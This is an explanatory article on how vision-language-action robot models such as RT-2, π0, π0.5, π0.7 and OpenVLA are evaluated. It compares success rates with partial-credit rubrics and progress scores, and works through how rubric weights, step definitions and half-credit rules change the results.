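# Partial-credit rubrics and task-progress scores in the evaluation of vision-language-action robot models

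## Robots that follow instructions, and how their trials are scored

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a machine-learning model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers compare VLAs by running them on real or simulated robots and scoring the results. The simplest score is the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task. Many evaluations also give points for partial progress, such as reaching the carrot or lifting it, and the rules for those points vary considerably between research groups.

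### What a VLA takes in and puts out

The name "vision-language-action model" comes from RT-2, a family of models that Google DeepMind announced in July 2023. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with vision-language models, which take images and text and output text, and trained them further on recordings of people steering robots around an office kitchen. They wrote the robots' movements as text so that the robot data would fit with the image and text data.

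At each step, RT-2 receives the current camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. It replies with eight whole numbers. One signals whether to end the attempt, three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how far it turns, and the last sets how far it opens. For each of the seven gripper settings, the model picks one of 256 levels. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest RT-2 ran one to three cycles a second, and moving a drinks can across a counter might take dozens of cycles, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Newer VLAs output several movements at once, up to 50 for the model π0. They usually also receive the robot's own position as input, according to Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled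 Robots*.

RT-2 outputs a stream of numbers that doesn't mark where reaching ends and grasping begins. Evaluators divide the movement into those stages themselves, and two evaluators can divide the same movement at different points.

### Trials, and why there are so few of them

A robot's policy is whatever chooses its actions, and a VLA is one kind of policy. A trial, which many papers call a "rollout" or "episode", is one attempt by a policy at one task from one starting arrangement of objects. The evaluator sets out the objects, gives the instruction, lets the policy run until it stops or time runs out, and records the result.

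Evaluating robots this way is slow. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for automating the process, notes that a person conventionally has to stay for the whole evaluation to watch the robot, reset the scene between trials and score each one. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), where a separate reasoning model directs the robot, a single real trial took roughly two to six minutes. At that pace, comparing four policies on ten tasks, with 20 trials per policy on each task, would take 800 trials and about 27 to 80 hours.

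Most groups run far fewer trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual range at 10 to 60. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports 10 real trials per task for NVIDIA's humanoid-robot model of the same name, but only five for one task because of a lack of time. Simulated trials are far cheaper, but simulated objects look and behave somewhat differently from real ones, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) still treats real tests as the gold standard. Luck strongly affects results from so few trials, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a result of 60% against 70% over 20 trials may be noise. This makes it appealing to record more about each trial than whether it succeeded.

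### One dropped carrot, three scores

In a hypothetical trial, a robot receives the instruction "put the carrot on the plate". It reaches for the carrot, grasps it, lifts it, carries it across the table and drops it beside the plate.

A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, so this trial counts as a failure, just as it would if the arm had never moved. To score it any other way, the evaluator needs a rubric, a written rule for how many points each event in a trial earns or loses. One simple rubric gives half a point for grasping the right object and a full point for finishing. The 2024 evaluation of the model OpenVLA used half-credit rules on some of its tests. Another rubric divides the task into stages, here reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and weights them equally.

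| Rubric | Points for the dropped carrot | Progress score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or nothing | 0 out of 1 | 0 |
| Half credit for grasping the carrot | 0.5 out of 1 | 50 |
| Four equal stages | 3 out of 4 | 75 |

Partial credit means points given to an unfinished trial. The progress score is the trial's points divided by the maximum, scaled from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and papers usually report its average over many trials. This average can hide differences between policies as much as the success rate does. Under the four-stage rubric, a policy that drops the carrot beside the plate in all 20 trials averages 75. A policy that places the carrot perfectly in 15 trials and never moves in the other five also averages 75, though few people would consider the two equally good.

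All-or-nothing scoring still needs a rule for when the goal must be met. *F4R* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if the goal is met at the end and the object stays in place after the robot lets go. Doubtful cases count as failures, and the person judging the videos does not know which method each one shows. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a trial as a success if the goal is met at any moment. A trial in which a carrot lands on the plate and then rolls off could pass under *SOLE-R1*'s rule but fails under *F4R*'s.

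A score's label can also be misleading. *GR00T N1* describes a partial scoring system for its real-robot tests but calls the result an average success rate. That figure is not directly comparable with a strict success rate from another paper.

### How Google DeepMind scored RT-2

RT-2 belongs to an earlier generation of models, but its evaluation set a pattern for later work. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials, a very large number for the field, but tested many instructions with only a few trials each.

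For familiar tasks, the RT-2 team reused the instructions from *RT-1* (2022), the paper on Google's much smaller earlier model. These covered more than 200 tasks, such as picking things up, knocking them over, standing them upright and opening drawers. The two main versions of RT-2 scored 91% and 93%, about the same as RT-1's 92%. (RT-1 had scored 97% on familiar tasks in its own paper.) The team also tested the models on more than 280 generalisation tasks with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings, running each instruction between one and five times. Both versions of RT-2 averaged 62% on these, compared with 32% for RT-1 and 35% for the best of the other comparison models.

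A third set of tests measured what the team called emergent skills, which meant following instructions that the robot data never covered and that depend on knowledge from the web. Symbol tests used instructions like "move apple to tree". Reasoning tests involved sums, logos, healthy snacks, colours and instructions in other languages. A third group asked the robot to move a drinks can to a picture of a particular person. The appendix lists 38 instructions, each run five times, for a total of 190 trials per model. The team ran all four models one after another in the same conditions. The larger RT-2 scored 60% overall and the smaller one 40%, against 17% for RT-1 and 11% for VC-1, a policy built on pretrained visual features.

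Neither the RT-1 paper nor its appendix defines success. The paper's list of skills describes each in one line, such as lifting the object off the surface or moving the first object near the second, but gives no distance that counts as near.

There is no sign of partial credit either, for moving to the right object or for anything else. The published numbers fit all-or-nothing scoring, because each of the 36 separate results in the emergent-skill tests matches a whole number of successes (93% on a group of 15 trials is 14 out of 15). Half points could add up to a whole number by chance, but they are very unlikely to do so in all 36 results.

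The appendix includes, as examples of failure, trials in which the robot moved to the right object. They come from Language Table, a tabletop setting where a robot arm pushes objects around. In these trials RT-2 went to the correct object first, as instructed, but could not control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was hard to steer because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass. The examples illustrate a weakness and are not scored, but they show that the team distinguished choosing the right object from handling it well, even though the reported scores do not reflect this distinction.

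That omission matters most for the emergent skills, which were supposed to test understanding. On the instructions naming celebrities, the larger RT-2 succeeded in 8 of 15 trials (53%). In each of the other seven, the robot may have taken the can to the wrong portrait, which would be a failure of recognition, or headed for the right one and fumbled the can, which would be a failure of motor control. The published score doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

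*RT-H* (2024), a later Google DeepMind paper, did score RT-2 by stages. It introduced a model, also called RT-H, that first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then the movement. The paper's appendix gives the share of trials that reached each step, which shows differences that would mostly be missing from a table of final success rates. When the task was to stand a bowl upright on the counter, RT-2 picked the bowl up in 20% of trials and RT-H in 50%, although RT-H then had trouble rotating it. Every method had a fairly low success rate at opening and closing a jar of pistachios, but RT-H got much further into the task than RT-2.

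### The case against success rate alone

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) make the fullest early argument for scoring more than success. They object both to success rate as a measure and to how carelessly papers report it. They write that many papers give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions, the success criteria, how the robot failed, or the statistical uncertainty.

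One paper describes three of its authors watching a robot that had to empty a cup of ice into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated over the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the trial a failure, and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing out the full criterion beforehand (cup picked up, all the ice in the sink, cup back on the table and still standing) and having someone other than the person who wrote it judge the trial.

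Differences in starting conditions can distort results even more. Two of the paper's shirt-folding policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time, but both always succeeded from three of the starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. If each policy had faced a different mix of arrangements, either could have scored much higher than the other. After the lab was reorganised, one of these policies failed all eight of its trials from arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 out of 20. The paper therefore recommends matching the arrangements and alternating the policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. RT-2's emergent-skill tests meet these standards fairly well, with a full list of instructions, a stated number of runs and all the models tested side by side, but they lack a definition of success.

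Kress-Gazit and colleagues want several measures in addition to the success rate. The first is a rubric of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers during the trial. In their best example, two robot arms each pick up a spatula, then flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Policy C finished the task in only 4 of 23 trials, but the rubric shows that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Nearly all its failures came when it tried to get the pancake off the surface afterwards, which it managed in five trials.

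They also propose conditions that a computer can check from the robot's recorded signals. One example requires the gripper to be above a set height whenever its sensor registers contact with a bowl, so that it does not scrape the table. They write these conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold and when. The check gives a yes or no for the whole trial and a number for how close the robot came to breaking the rule. They also measure how smoothly the robot moves. One successful trial at pushing the bowl took 4 seconds, while another took 15 because the arm kept moving back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Finally, they ask for statistical analysis and a description of the common failures.

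The last of these can distinguish policies with similar success rates. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 trials out of 20, a difference too small to justify preferring either. But six of the first policy's seven failures were failed grasps or early drops, while the second policy picked the bar up in every trial and failed while moving it to the tray, so a researcher would fix them in different ways.

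Others have since also criticized success rates for hiding differences among failures and among successes. Snyder and colleagues point out that a policy that gets 90% of the way through a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0%. Valle and colleagues had three experts grade 908 successful trials by three VLAs and found large differences in quality. Some robots hit objects or dropped things repeatedly before they happened to reach the correct final state. NVIDIA cites both problems as reasons for adding graded scores to RoboLab, its benchmark for robot policies. Stage points solve only the first problem, because a clumsy success still earns all of them unless the rubric also deducts points.

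The success rate still matters, because someone who wants a pancake has no use for one that never reaches the plate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues include overall success as one item in their rubric but do not add the items into a total, so they don't need to decide how much credit to give for flipping the pancake.

A progress score does need that decision. Suppose each spatula, the flip, the pick-up and the finished task earn one point each. The three pancake policies then average about 93%, 86% and 68% of the available points, compared with success rates of 83%, 65% and 17%. The order stays the same, but policy C is now much closer to the other two. If the rubric stopped at the flip, C would tie with A on a perfect score and overtake B, which missed one flip in 17.

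The 75 points for the dropped carrot also may not show that the policy followed the instruction. If the carrot was the only loose object on the table, a policy that ignored the instruction completely could have earned the same score. For any partial-credit rubric, it therefore matters what the extra points measure and whether they change which policy scores highest.

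## How a rubric turns a trial into points

Evaluators can give points for an unfinished task by counting the objects that end up in the right place, counting the steps the robot carries out, or noting how far it got along a list of milestones. Some also deduct points for mistakes. The arithmetic is nearly the same in every case, but evaluators differ in what they count, which is easy to miss in a table of results.

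### A point for each object

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used simple counts to score several of its tests of π0, a VLA from 2024. In one test, called table bussing, the robot clears a table by putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. The easy version has seven objects and the hard one has 12, and the robot gets a point for each object it puts in the correct bin (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). A robot that sorts five objects correctly scores 71 out of 100 on the easy version (5 ÷ 7) and 42 on the hard one (5 ÷ 12). The hard version also has awkward arrangements, such as a chopstick on top of rubbish.

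Grocery bagging is scored the same way, with a point for each of seven items the robot puts in a bag. Unlike in bussing, where the robot has to pick a bin for each object, every item belongs in the bag, so a robot can earn full marks without telling the items apart.

Even in bussing, a robot can earn some points without choosing between bins. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a 12-object bussing test for a newer model from the same company: seven dishes and utensils, and five pieces of rubbish. A robot that put everything in one bin would score 58 or 42 out of 100, depending on the bin. A reader who expects a robot that can't sort to score zero would overrate it.

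In that 12-object test, called Reverse Bussing, evaluators tell the robot to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of what it saw in training. The points therefore depend on following the instruction. A robot that ignored it and sorted everything the usual way would score 0 out of 12, however well it handled the objects.

A rubric that counts only the objects placed in the bin gives no credit for handling them. A robot that carries a plate most of the way to the bin and drops it scores the same as one that never touches the plate.

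### A point for each step

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) gave points for intermediate steps when they tested π0.5, a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. Their four main tasks have different maximum scores.

| Task | What earns a point | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishes in sink | Picking up each of four dishes; placing each one in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Picking up the object; opening the drawer; putting the object in; closing the drawer with the object inside | 4 |
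| Laundry in basket | Going to the garment and picking it up; placing it in or on the basket; getting it fully inside | 3 |
| Make the bed | Covering the sheets with the blanket; placing the first pillow; placing the second pillow; straightening the blanket very neatly; placing both pillows very neatly | 5 |

Suppose a robot picks up all four dishes, places two in the sink and drops the other two on the counter. It earns four points for picking up and two for placing, so it scores 6 out of 8, or 75%.

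Another published rubric would give the same trial a lower score. One task in *TF²-Steering* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is to put four objects on a plate, and each object on the plate earns 0.25, or 25 points out of 100. A robot that picks up four objects and delivers two would score 50. The dishes rubric gives 25 points more, all for picking up the two dishes that the robot then dropped.

The bed rubric gives two of its five points for neatness. If the blanket covers the sheets and both pillows are at the head of the bed, but everything is crooked, the robot scores 60 out of 100, although many people would say that the bed was made. A very neat blanket with only one pillow in place also scores 60, even though that bed is unfinished. Neatness points separate careful successes from clumsy ones, but they also mean that a robot can finish the task and still score below 100.

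π0 has similar points in some of its tests. Stacking bowls and folding a towel are each out of three, with one point for neatness, so a finished but untidy job scores 67. Assembling a cardboard box is out of five, and an untidy box scores 80.

The rubrics for π0.7 cover longer tasks. In the most detailed one, the robot changes the bag in a kitchen bin for a maximum of 12 points:

| Part of the task | Points |
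| --- | --- |
| Getting the bin out | 2 for opening the cabinet under the sink, 1 for moving the bin onto the floor |
| Removing the old bag | 1 for pulling it away from the corners, 1 for lifting it out, 1 for putting it on the floor |
| Fitting the new bag | 1 for picking it up, 1 for opening it, 1 for fitting it around the rim |
| Putting the bin back | 2 for returning it to the cabinet, 1 for closing the door |

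Two of the steps earn double points, so each of the four parts is worth three points. This equal weighting gives a lot of credit for moving the bin around. Read literally, the rubric would give a score of 50 to a robot that took the bin out, put it straight back and closed the door without removing the old bag.

### The weighted sum behind the points

All of these rubrics have the same form. Each has a list of items, and each item has a weight, which is its share of the maximum score. The progress score S is the sum of the weights of the items that the robot achieved:

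S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here wₖ is the weight of item k, and zₖ is 1 if the robot achieved that item and 0 if it didn't. The weights add up to 1. The dishes rubric has eight items with a weight of 1/8 each. The bin-bag rubric has ten items, two with a weight of 1/6 and eight with a weight of 1/12. All-or-nothing scoring is the case where the finished task is the only item and has a weight of 1.

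Averaging over many trials keeps the same form. Each zₖ becomes rₖ, the share of trials in which the robot achieved item k:

average S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

When the items are successive stages, rₖ is the stage-reach rate, the share of trials that got at least as far as stage k. Suppose that in ten trials of the drawer task, a robot picks up the object nine times, opens the drawer eight times, gets the object inside six times and closes the drawer five times. The average score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.7, or 70 out of 100. The robot fails most often between opening the drawer and getting the object inside, which can be seen from the four rates but not from the average alone.

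If a paper reports both the average progress score and the success rate, readers can calculate the average score of the failed trials, provided that every successful trial earns full marks. With the average progress score P and the success rate R written as fractions, the successes contribute R to P and the failures contribute the rest, so the failed trials average (P − R) ÷ (1 − R).

π0.7's shirt-folding test makes this calculation possible. The robot earns one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result, and only a full six points counts as success. Ai and colleagues compared the model with ten experienced people who steered the same robot by remote control. Neither the people nor the model had folded shirts with that robot before. The people averaged 90.9% progress with an 80.6% success rate, and the model averaged 85.6% with an 80% success rate. The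 people's failed attempts therefore earned about 53% of the points on average, while the model's earned about 28%. The two succeeded almost equally often, but when the model failed, it usually failed worse.

### Milestones where only the furthest counts

Some rubrics assign a score to each milestone, and a trial gets the score of the furthest milestone the robot reached. Chen and colleagues used this method for five of their six real-robot tasks. In the task of zipping a bag closed, the robot scores 0.2 if its left hand lifts the bag, 0.6 if its right hand begins to pull the zipper, and 1.0 if the zipper closes fully.

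This still fits the weighted sum if each weight is the increase from one milestone to the next. The zipper weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and zₖ is 1 if the robot reached milestone k or any later one. A half-closed zipper scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

The whiteboard, bottle-cap and cup-splitting tasks use the same values. In the dropper task, the score reaches 0.2 when the robot grasps the dropper, 0.8 when it moves liquid into a beaker and 1.0 when it puts the dropper back. The three steps are therefore worth 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the last step counts half as much as in the zipper task. This weighting seems reasonable because moving the liquid is the point of the task, but it is still a judgement about what matters.

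*AHA-WAM* (2026), which describes a robot model that learns to predict video as well as actions, divides each of its four real-robot tasks into three ordered stages of equal weight. To store a plate, for example, the robot grasps it with the left hand, passes it to the right hand, and puts it in a rack. A trial scores from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as success.

With three milestones in every case, the three sets of values give these scores out of 100:

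| Furthest milestone | *AHA-WAM* | Chen and colleagues, zipper | Chen and colleagues, dropper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 67 | 60 | 80 |
| Third | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A robot that always stops after the second milestone could average 60, 67 or 80, depending on how the rubric weights the milestones. The weights can also change which of two models scores higher.

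Chen and colleagues call their average a "progress success rate", but it doesn't measure how often the robot finished the task. Their own model scored 60% on the zipper over 20 trials. The score would be the same whether the robot began pulling the zipper in every trial but never closed it, or closed it in 12 trials and achieved nothing in the other eight. The paper reports only progress scores for its real-robot tests, so the true success rate on this task could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

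### Deductions and needless actions

A rubric can also subtract points. π0.7's table-setting test gives one point for each of seven items, such as a placemat, a cup and a napkin, that the robot puts in a suitable place. The evaluator can also deduct a point for a critically wrong placement. Suppose the robot places five items well, puts one somewhere critically wrong and never gets to the last. It scores 5 out of 7 (71%) without the deduction and 4 out of 7 (57%) with it. Under this rubric, the evaluator decides which mistakes are critical, so two people could score the same table 14 percentage points apart.

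An evaluator can also start from full marks and subtract. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 83.5 out of 100 for a robot that watches a video of a person doing a task and then does it itself, tested on six tasks that were not in its training data. A score out of 100 can come from adding or subtracting, and the two methods agree as long as the evaluator subtracts only for missing items. For the dropped carrot, adding three stages at 25 points each gives 75, and so does subtracting 25 from 100 for the missing placement.

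The methods differ when the evaluator subtracts points for faults that aren't steps in the task, such as bumping into a cup. A robot can bump into things any number of times, so the rubric needs a rule that stops the score from falling below zero. It also needs a deduction for unfinished work, because a robot that never moves makes no mistakes and would otherwise keep all 100 points.

Needless actions are a fault that is easiest to count when the robot works through a list of named actions, as it does in PLanAR. In this system, a vision-language model plans actions such as "pick" and "place" and can check the camera images after each one. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports a task progress score for some of its tests. Sorting three objects takes six actions, a pick and a place for each object.

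Hypothetically, an evaluator could multiply the progress score by the number of actions needed and divide by the number taken. If sorting three objects needed six actions, a robot that sorted them all in eight would score 75 instead of 100. This formula would penalise pointless movements, but it would equally penalise picking up an object the robot had dropped.

One of π0.7's rubrics penalizes a needless action without a formula. The robot has to fetch a sponge from a drawer, and one of the four points is for opening the right drawer on the first try. A robot that opens the wrong drawer first can score at most 75%.

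### How finely each part is divided

When every item earns one point, dividing part of a task into more items gives that part more weight. This is why the trial with the dropped carrot can score either 50 or 75. With one point for picking up the carrot and one for placing it, placing is half the score. If the evaluator divides picking up into reaching, grasping and lifting, placing falls to a quarter, even if the evaluator only wanted a more detailed record.

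Published rubrics make this choice differently, sometimes within one paper. When π0.7 peels a vegetable, it earns one point for peeling up to a quarter of it and another for each further quarter, which makes four of the nine points. When it slices a zucchini, it earns one of three points for slicing, and only if it cuts the whole zucchini into thin, even slices. The other two points are for picking up the knife correctly and returning it safely to the side of the board. Peeling half a vegetable therefore earns half the peeling points, while slicing half a zucchini earns nothing for slicing. A robot can still score 67 on the zucchini task without cutting anything, as long as it picks up the knife and puts it back properly.

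Rubrics for scooping tasks can also give different scores for much the same mistake. For putting rice in a cooker, π0.7's rubric gives separate points for picking up the scoop, scooping the rice and pouring it in, so a robot that fills the scoop but misses the cooker scores 2 out of 3. In *AHA-WAM*'s soy-milk task, the first point is for moving a cup to the middle of the workspace, and the second requires the robot both to scoop the powder and to pour it into the cup. A robot that fills the spoon but misses the cup scores 1 out of 3.

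Grouping several objects into one item also changes the score. In one π0.7 test, the robot empties eight imitation fries from an air fryer onto a plate. It gets one point for picking up all the fries and another for getting them all onto the plate. If one fry lands on the table, the robot scores 50%. If the rubric instead gave one point for each fry on the plate, the robot would score 88%.

Dividing a task into scored items always involves a judgement about which parts matter more, even if every item earns equal points. With equal points, a part's weight depends on how many items the rubric's writer splits it into. An evaluator who wants a long, detailed list can keep the number of steps from setting the weights by first deciding how much each main part is worth and then dividing those points among its steps. The double points in the bin-bag rubric have this effect.

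### When a robot skips a step

Robots don't always complete steps in the order the evaluator expected, so a rubric needs a rule for trials in which the robot completes a later step but misses an earlier one. The evaluator can count each completed step independently, give credit for the furthest completed step and every step before it, or stop counting at the first missed step.

*AHA-WAM*'s desk-tidying task shows how much a score can depend on the counting rule. The stages are putting objects such as a banana and a carrot on a plate, putting a pen and a tool in a basket, and putting a roll of plastic bags in the basket. If the robot fails with the banana but does everything else, counting each stage independently gives 67, crediting the furthest stage completed gives 100, and stopping at the first miss gives 0. *AHA-WAM* reserves the top score for a completed task, which rules out 100, but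 its published criteria don't specify whether the score should be 67 or 0.

Black and colleagues added one such rule to the drawer task for π0.5, where closing the drawer earns a point only if the object is inside. A robot that opens and closes the drawer without putting anything in scores 1 out of 4. The drawer task in the earlier π0 tests has no such condition. A robot earns one point for opening the drawer, one for each of three items and one for closing it, so opening and closing an empty drawer scores 2 out of 5. In π0's microwave task, a robot that opens and closes the door but leaves the food container on the table scores 2 out of 4.

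The missing condition matters more when the test is about following an instruction. In another of π0.7's reversed tasks, the robot has to move a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. The rubric gives one point for taking the plate out of the microwave, one for putting it in the fridge, and four for opening and closing the two doors. Read literally, it would give 67% to a robot that opened and closed both doors out of habit but never touched the plate. A robot that acted out of habit in Reverse Bussing would score zero. Ai and colleagues use both tasks to test whether a model can overcome the patterns in its training data, but the points in Reverse Bussing are much better evidence of that.

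Under strict rules, however, a robot can lose points for doing the task in a good way that the evaluator didn't think of. π0.7's rubric for putting a pouch in a backpack gives one point each for picking up the pouch, grasping the backpack and placing the pouch inside. A robot that dropped the pouch neatly into an open backpack without grasping the backpack would lose one of the three points for skipping a step it didn't need.

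Ai and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut in a similar task, putting shirts into a paper bag. People recorded the training data on a smaller two-armed robot, using one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. On a larger one-armed robot, the model picked up the shirts and put them in from above. The rubric gives points only for picking up the correct shirts and getting them fully into the bag, so the model lost no points for using a different method. Rubrics that give points for particular movements instead of results favor robots that copy the expected method.

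### Combining tasks with different maximum scores

Researchers usually want one score for several tasks, but the tasks rarely have the same maximum number of points. Black and colleagues converted the points for each π0.5 task into a percentage before averaging across tasks. Chen and colleagues also gave each of their six tasks equal weight.

Adding up raw points would give a different result from averaging over tasks. The four household tasks for π0.5 have 20 points in total, including eight for the dishes and three for the laundry. If one policy gets full marks on the dishes and half marks on everything else, and another gets full marks on the laundry and half marks on everything else, both average 62.5% across tasks. With pooled points, the first gets 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the second gets 11.5, or 57.5%. The first policy comes out well ahead only because there were four dishes near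 the sink and one garment on the floor.

Weighting tasks equally avoids that problem, but the average can still mix different kinds of score. In Chen and colleagues' results, the 70% for the fruit task means that the robot put 56 of 80 objects on the plate over 20 trials, while the 60% for the zipper task is an average of milestone values. The overall figure of 71.5% includes both.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score trials that end early. In the π0.5 tests, the team removed trials it had to cancel because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. If a policy averages 75 over eight trials and two more end early, removing those two keeps its score at 75, while counting them as zeros lowers it to 60. Removing a trial makes sense if a motor overheats for reasons unrelated to the policy, but it is harder to justify if the policy's own movements caused the fault.

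### Tasks that stay pass or fail

Physical Intelligence still scores some tasks as success or failure. In its 2024 tests of π0, it scored shirt folding this way. The robot started with a T-shirt flat on the table and had about five minutes to fold in the sleeves and fold the shirt in half along its length. It made two attempts with each of five shirts. The paper gives no reason for scoring this task differently from the others.

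π0.7 has four such tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box. These come from the tests of an earlier model, π\*0.6, and Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with versions of that model that specialised in one task each. They report the success rate and the throughput, meaning the number of successes per hour, for these four tasks and progress scores for their other tests of dexterity. Throughput needs a clear rule for what counts as one success, so scoring the tasks as pass or fail suits the comparison.

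Similar tasks can be pass or fail in one evaluation and earn partial credit in another, so the choice doesn't seem to follow from the task itself. In the π0 tests, laundry folding was worth four points: taking the garment out of a bin, flattening it, folding it, and placing it on the stack. Building a box was worth five. Both tasks are pass or fail for π0.7. Folding a shirt that starts flat on the table was pass or fail for π0 but is worth six points for π0.7. Readers therefore can't directly compare scores from different papers for tasks with similar names.

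### Where a step begins and ends

Even when a rubric's steps are clear, it needs a rule for deciding when each one is complete. A step can be partly complete, as when a garment hangs half out of the basket. π0.5's laundry rubric therefore gives one point for getting the garment into or onto the basket and another for getting it fully inside. The shirt-folding rubric for π0.7 requires the edge of the cloth to be no more than five inches from where it should be. RT-1's description of moving one object "near" another gave no maximum distance.

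The beginning of a step matters just as much, because it determines when the robot earns its first points. For unloading a dryer, π0 earned a point for approaching the dryer properly. In π0.5's laundry task, a robot that has driven up to the garment earns nothing until it picks the garment up. Chen and colleagues give the first 0.2 for grasping the eraser in the whiteboard task, but for lifting the bag in the zipper task. A robot that grasps an object but loses its grip before lifting it would earn the first milestone under the whiteboard rule and nothing under the zipper rule.

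A rubric could give the first point when the gripper is near the carrot, when it touches the carrot, or when the carrot leaves the table. A policy that always moves to the carrot but never grips it scores 25 out of 100 in every trial if the rubric gives equal points for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and 0 if it gives points only for lifting and placing. When there are several objects on the table, the point for reaching also depends on which object the policy went to, so reaching is the first step where a rubric can give credit for choosing the right one.

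## Half credit for moving towards the right object

In 2024, OpenVLA's developers tested the model on tasks in which a robot could earn half a point just by moving towards the object named in the instruction. A policy can earn that half point by following the instruction and then fumbling the object, or by ignoring the instruction and happening to head the right way.

### OpenVLA's half points

*OpenVLA* (2024) compares its 7-billion-parameter model with three earlier policies. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter VLA related to RT-2. RT-1-X and Octo are far smaller and were trained from scratch on robot data.

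In the largest test, each policy controlled a WidowX robot arm at a kitchen sink on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task. Nine tasks were scored pass or fail, and the other eight also allowed half a point for partial progress.

| What earns half a point | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Moving towards the correct object | Eggplant into pot, with clutter; yellow corn on pink plate; three language tasks |
| Touching the object | Lift eggplant |
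| Grasping the object and touching the destination with it | Carrot on raised plate; blue cup on pink cup |

The half point is much harder to earn in some tasks than in others. In the blue cup task, the robot has to grasp the cup and carry it until it touches the pink one, which is most of the task. In the corn task, the robot only has to move towards the corn. The rule for moving towards an object sets no minimum distance, and it doesn't cover a robot that starts towards one object and then turns to another.

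Very similar tasks can also have different scoring rules. If the robot touches the plate with the carrot and then drops the carrot in the sink, it earns half a point when the plate is raised and nothing when the plate is at its usual height. On a second robot, the team scored all 12 tasks as pass or fail. The results table for the WidowX labels the totals "successes" even though they include half points.

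### Two instructions for the same scene

Three of the WidowX tasks test whether a policy follows the instruction. In the first, the scene contains an eggplant and a red bottle. The evaluators tell the robot to put the eggplant in the pot, then reset the scene and ask for the red bottle instead. They do this with five starting arrangements, for ten trials in total. The second task is to lift either some cheese or a red chili pepper, and the third is to put either a blue or a pink cup on a plate.

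Because the starting picture is the same in both trials of a pair, only the instruction can tell the policy which object to choose. These are the scores out of 10, including half points:

| Task | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eggplant or red bottle into pot | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Lift cheese or red chili pepper | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Blue or pink cup on plate | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

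A useful baseline for these numbers is the score of a policy that ignores the instruction. Suppose the policy always goes to the same object in a given arrangement, perhaps the nearer one. That object is the right one in one trial of each pair, so the policy goes to the right object in five of the ten trials. If it only approaches the object, it earns five half points, or 2.5. If it always finishes the task with the object it chose, it earns five full points. A policy that chose at random in every trial would average the same scores.

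A policy that always chooses the right object but never finishes the task earns ten half points, for a total of 5. A policy that ignores the instruction but handles objects perfectly can also score 5, so the total alone doesn't distinguish poor instruction following from poor object handling.

More generally, suppose the robot moves towards the right object in A of the ten trials and finishes the task in F of them. Each finished trial earns one half point for moving towards the object and another for finishing, so

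score = (A + F) ÷ 2

The published score gives the sum of A and F but not the split between them. RT-1-X could have scored 5 on the cups by going to the right cup five times and finishing every time, by going to the right cup ten times and never finishing, or by any combination in between, such as going to the right cup eight times and finishing twice.

Adding up the three tasks gives the following limits for each model, out of 30 trials:

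| Model | Points | Trials with the right object | Trials finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-1-X | 9 | 10 to 18 | 0 to 8 |
| Octo | 12 | 13 to 23 | 1 to 11 |
| RT-2-X | 25.5 | 27 to 30 | 21 to 24 |
| OpenVLA | 27 | 28 to 30 | 24 to 26 |

A policy that ignored the instruction but always went to one of the two objects would reach the right one in 15 of the trials. RT-2-X and OpenVLA did far better than that, so they must have used the instruction. The scores don't show which model chose the right object more often, but OpenVLA finished at least as many trials as RT-2-X.

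The two weaker models, RT-1-X and Octo, could each have moved towards the right object in 15 trials. Octo scored higher on all three tasks, but this doesn't show that it followed instructions better. RT-1-X could have gone to the right object in 18 trials and Octo in only 13, with Octo still scoring higher because it finished more of them.

RT-1-X's low score of 1.5 on the cheese and pepper means that it moved towards the right object in at most three of ten trials. A policy that always went to the same object would have moved towards the right one in five, so RT-1-X must have done something else. The paper mentions that RT-1-X and Octo sometimes waved the arm around aimlessly, which would fit this score.

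Results for each pair of trials would settle most of these questions. If a policy always went for the nearer object, exactly one trial in every pair would earn points. The paper pools all ten trials, so readers can't check for that pattern.

### First contact with three objects

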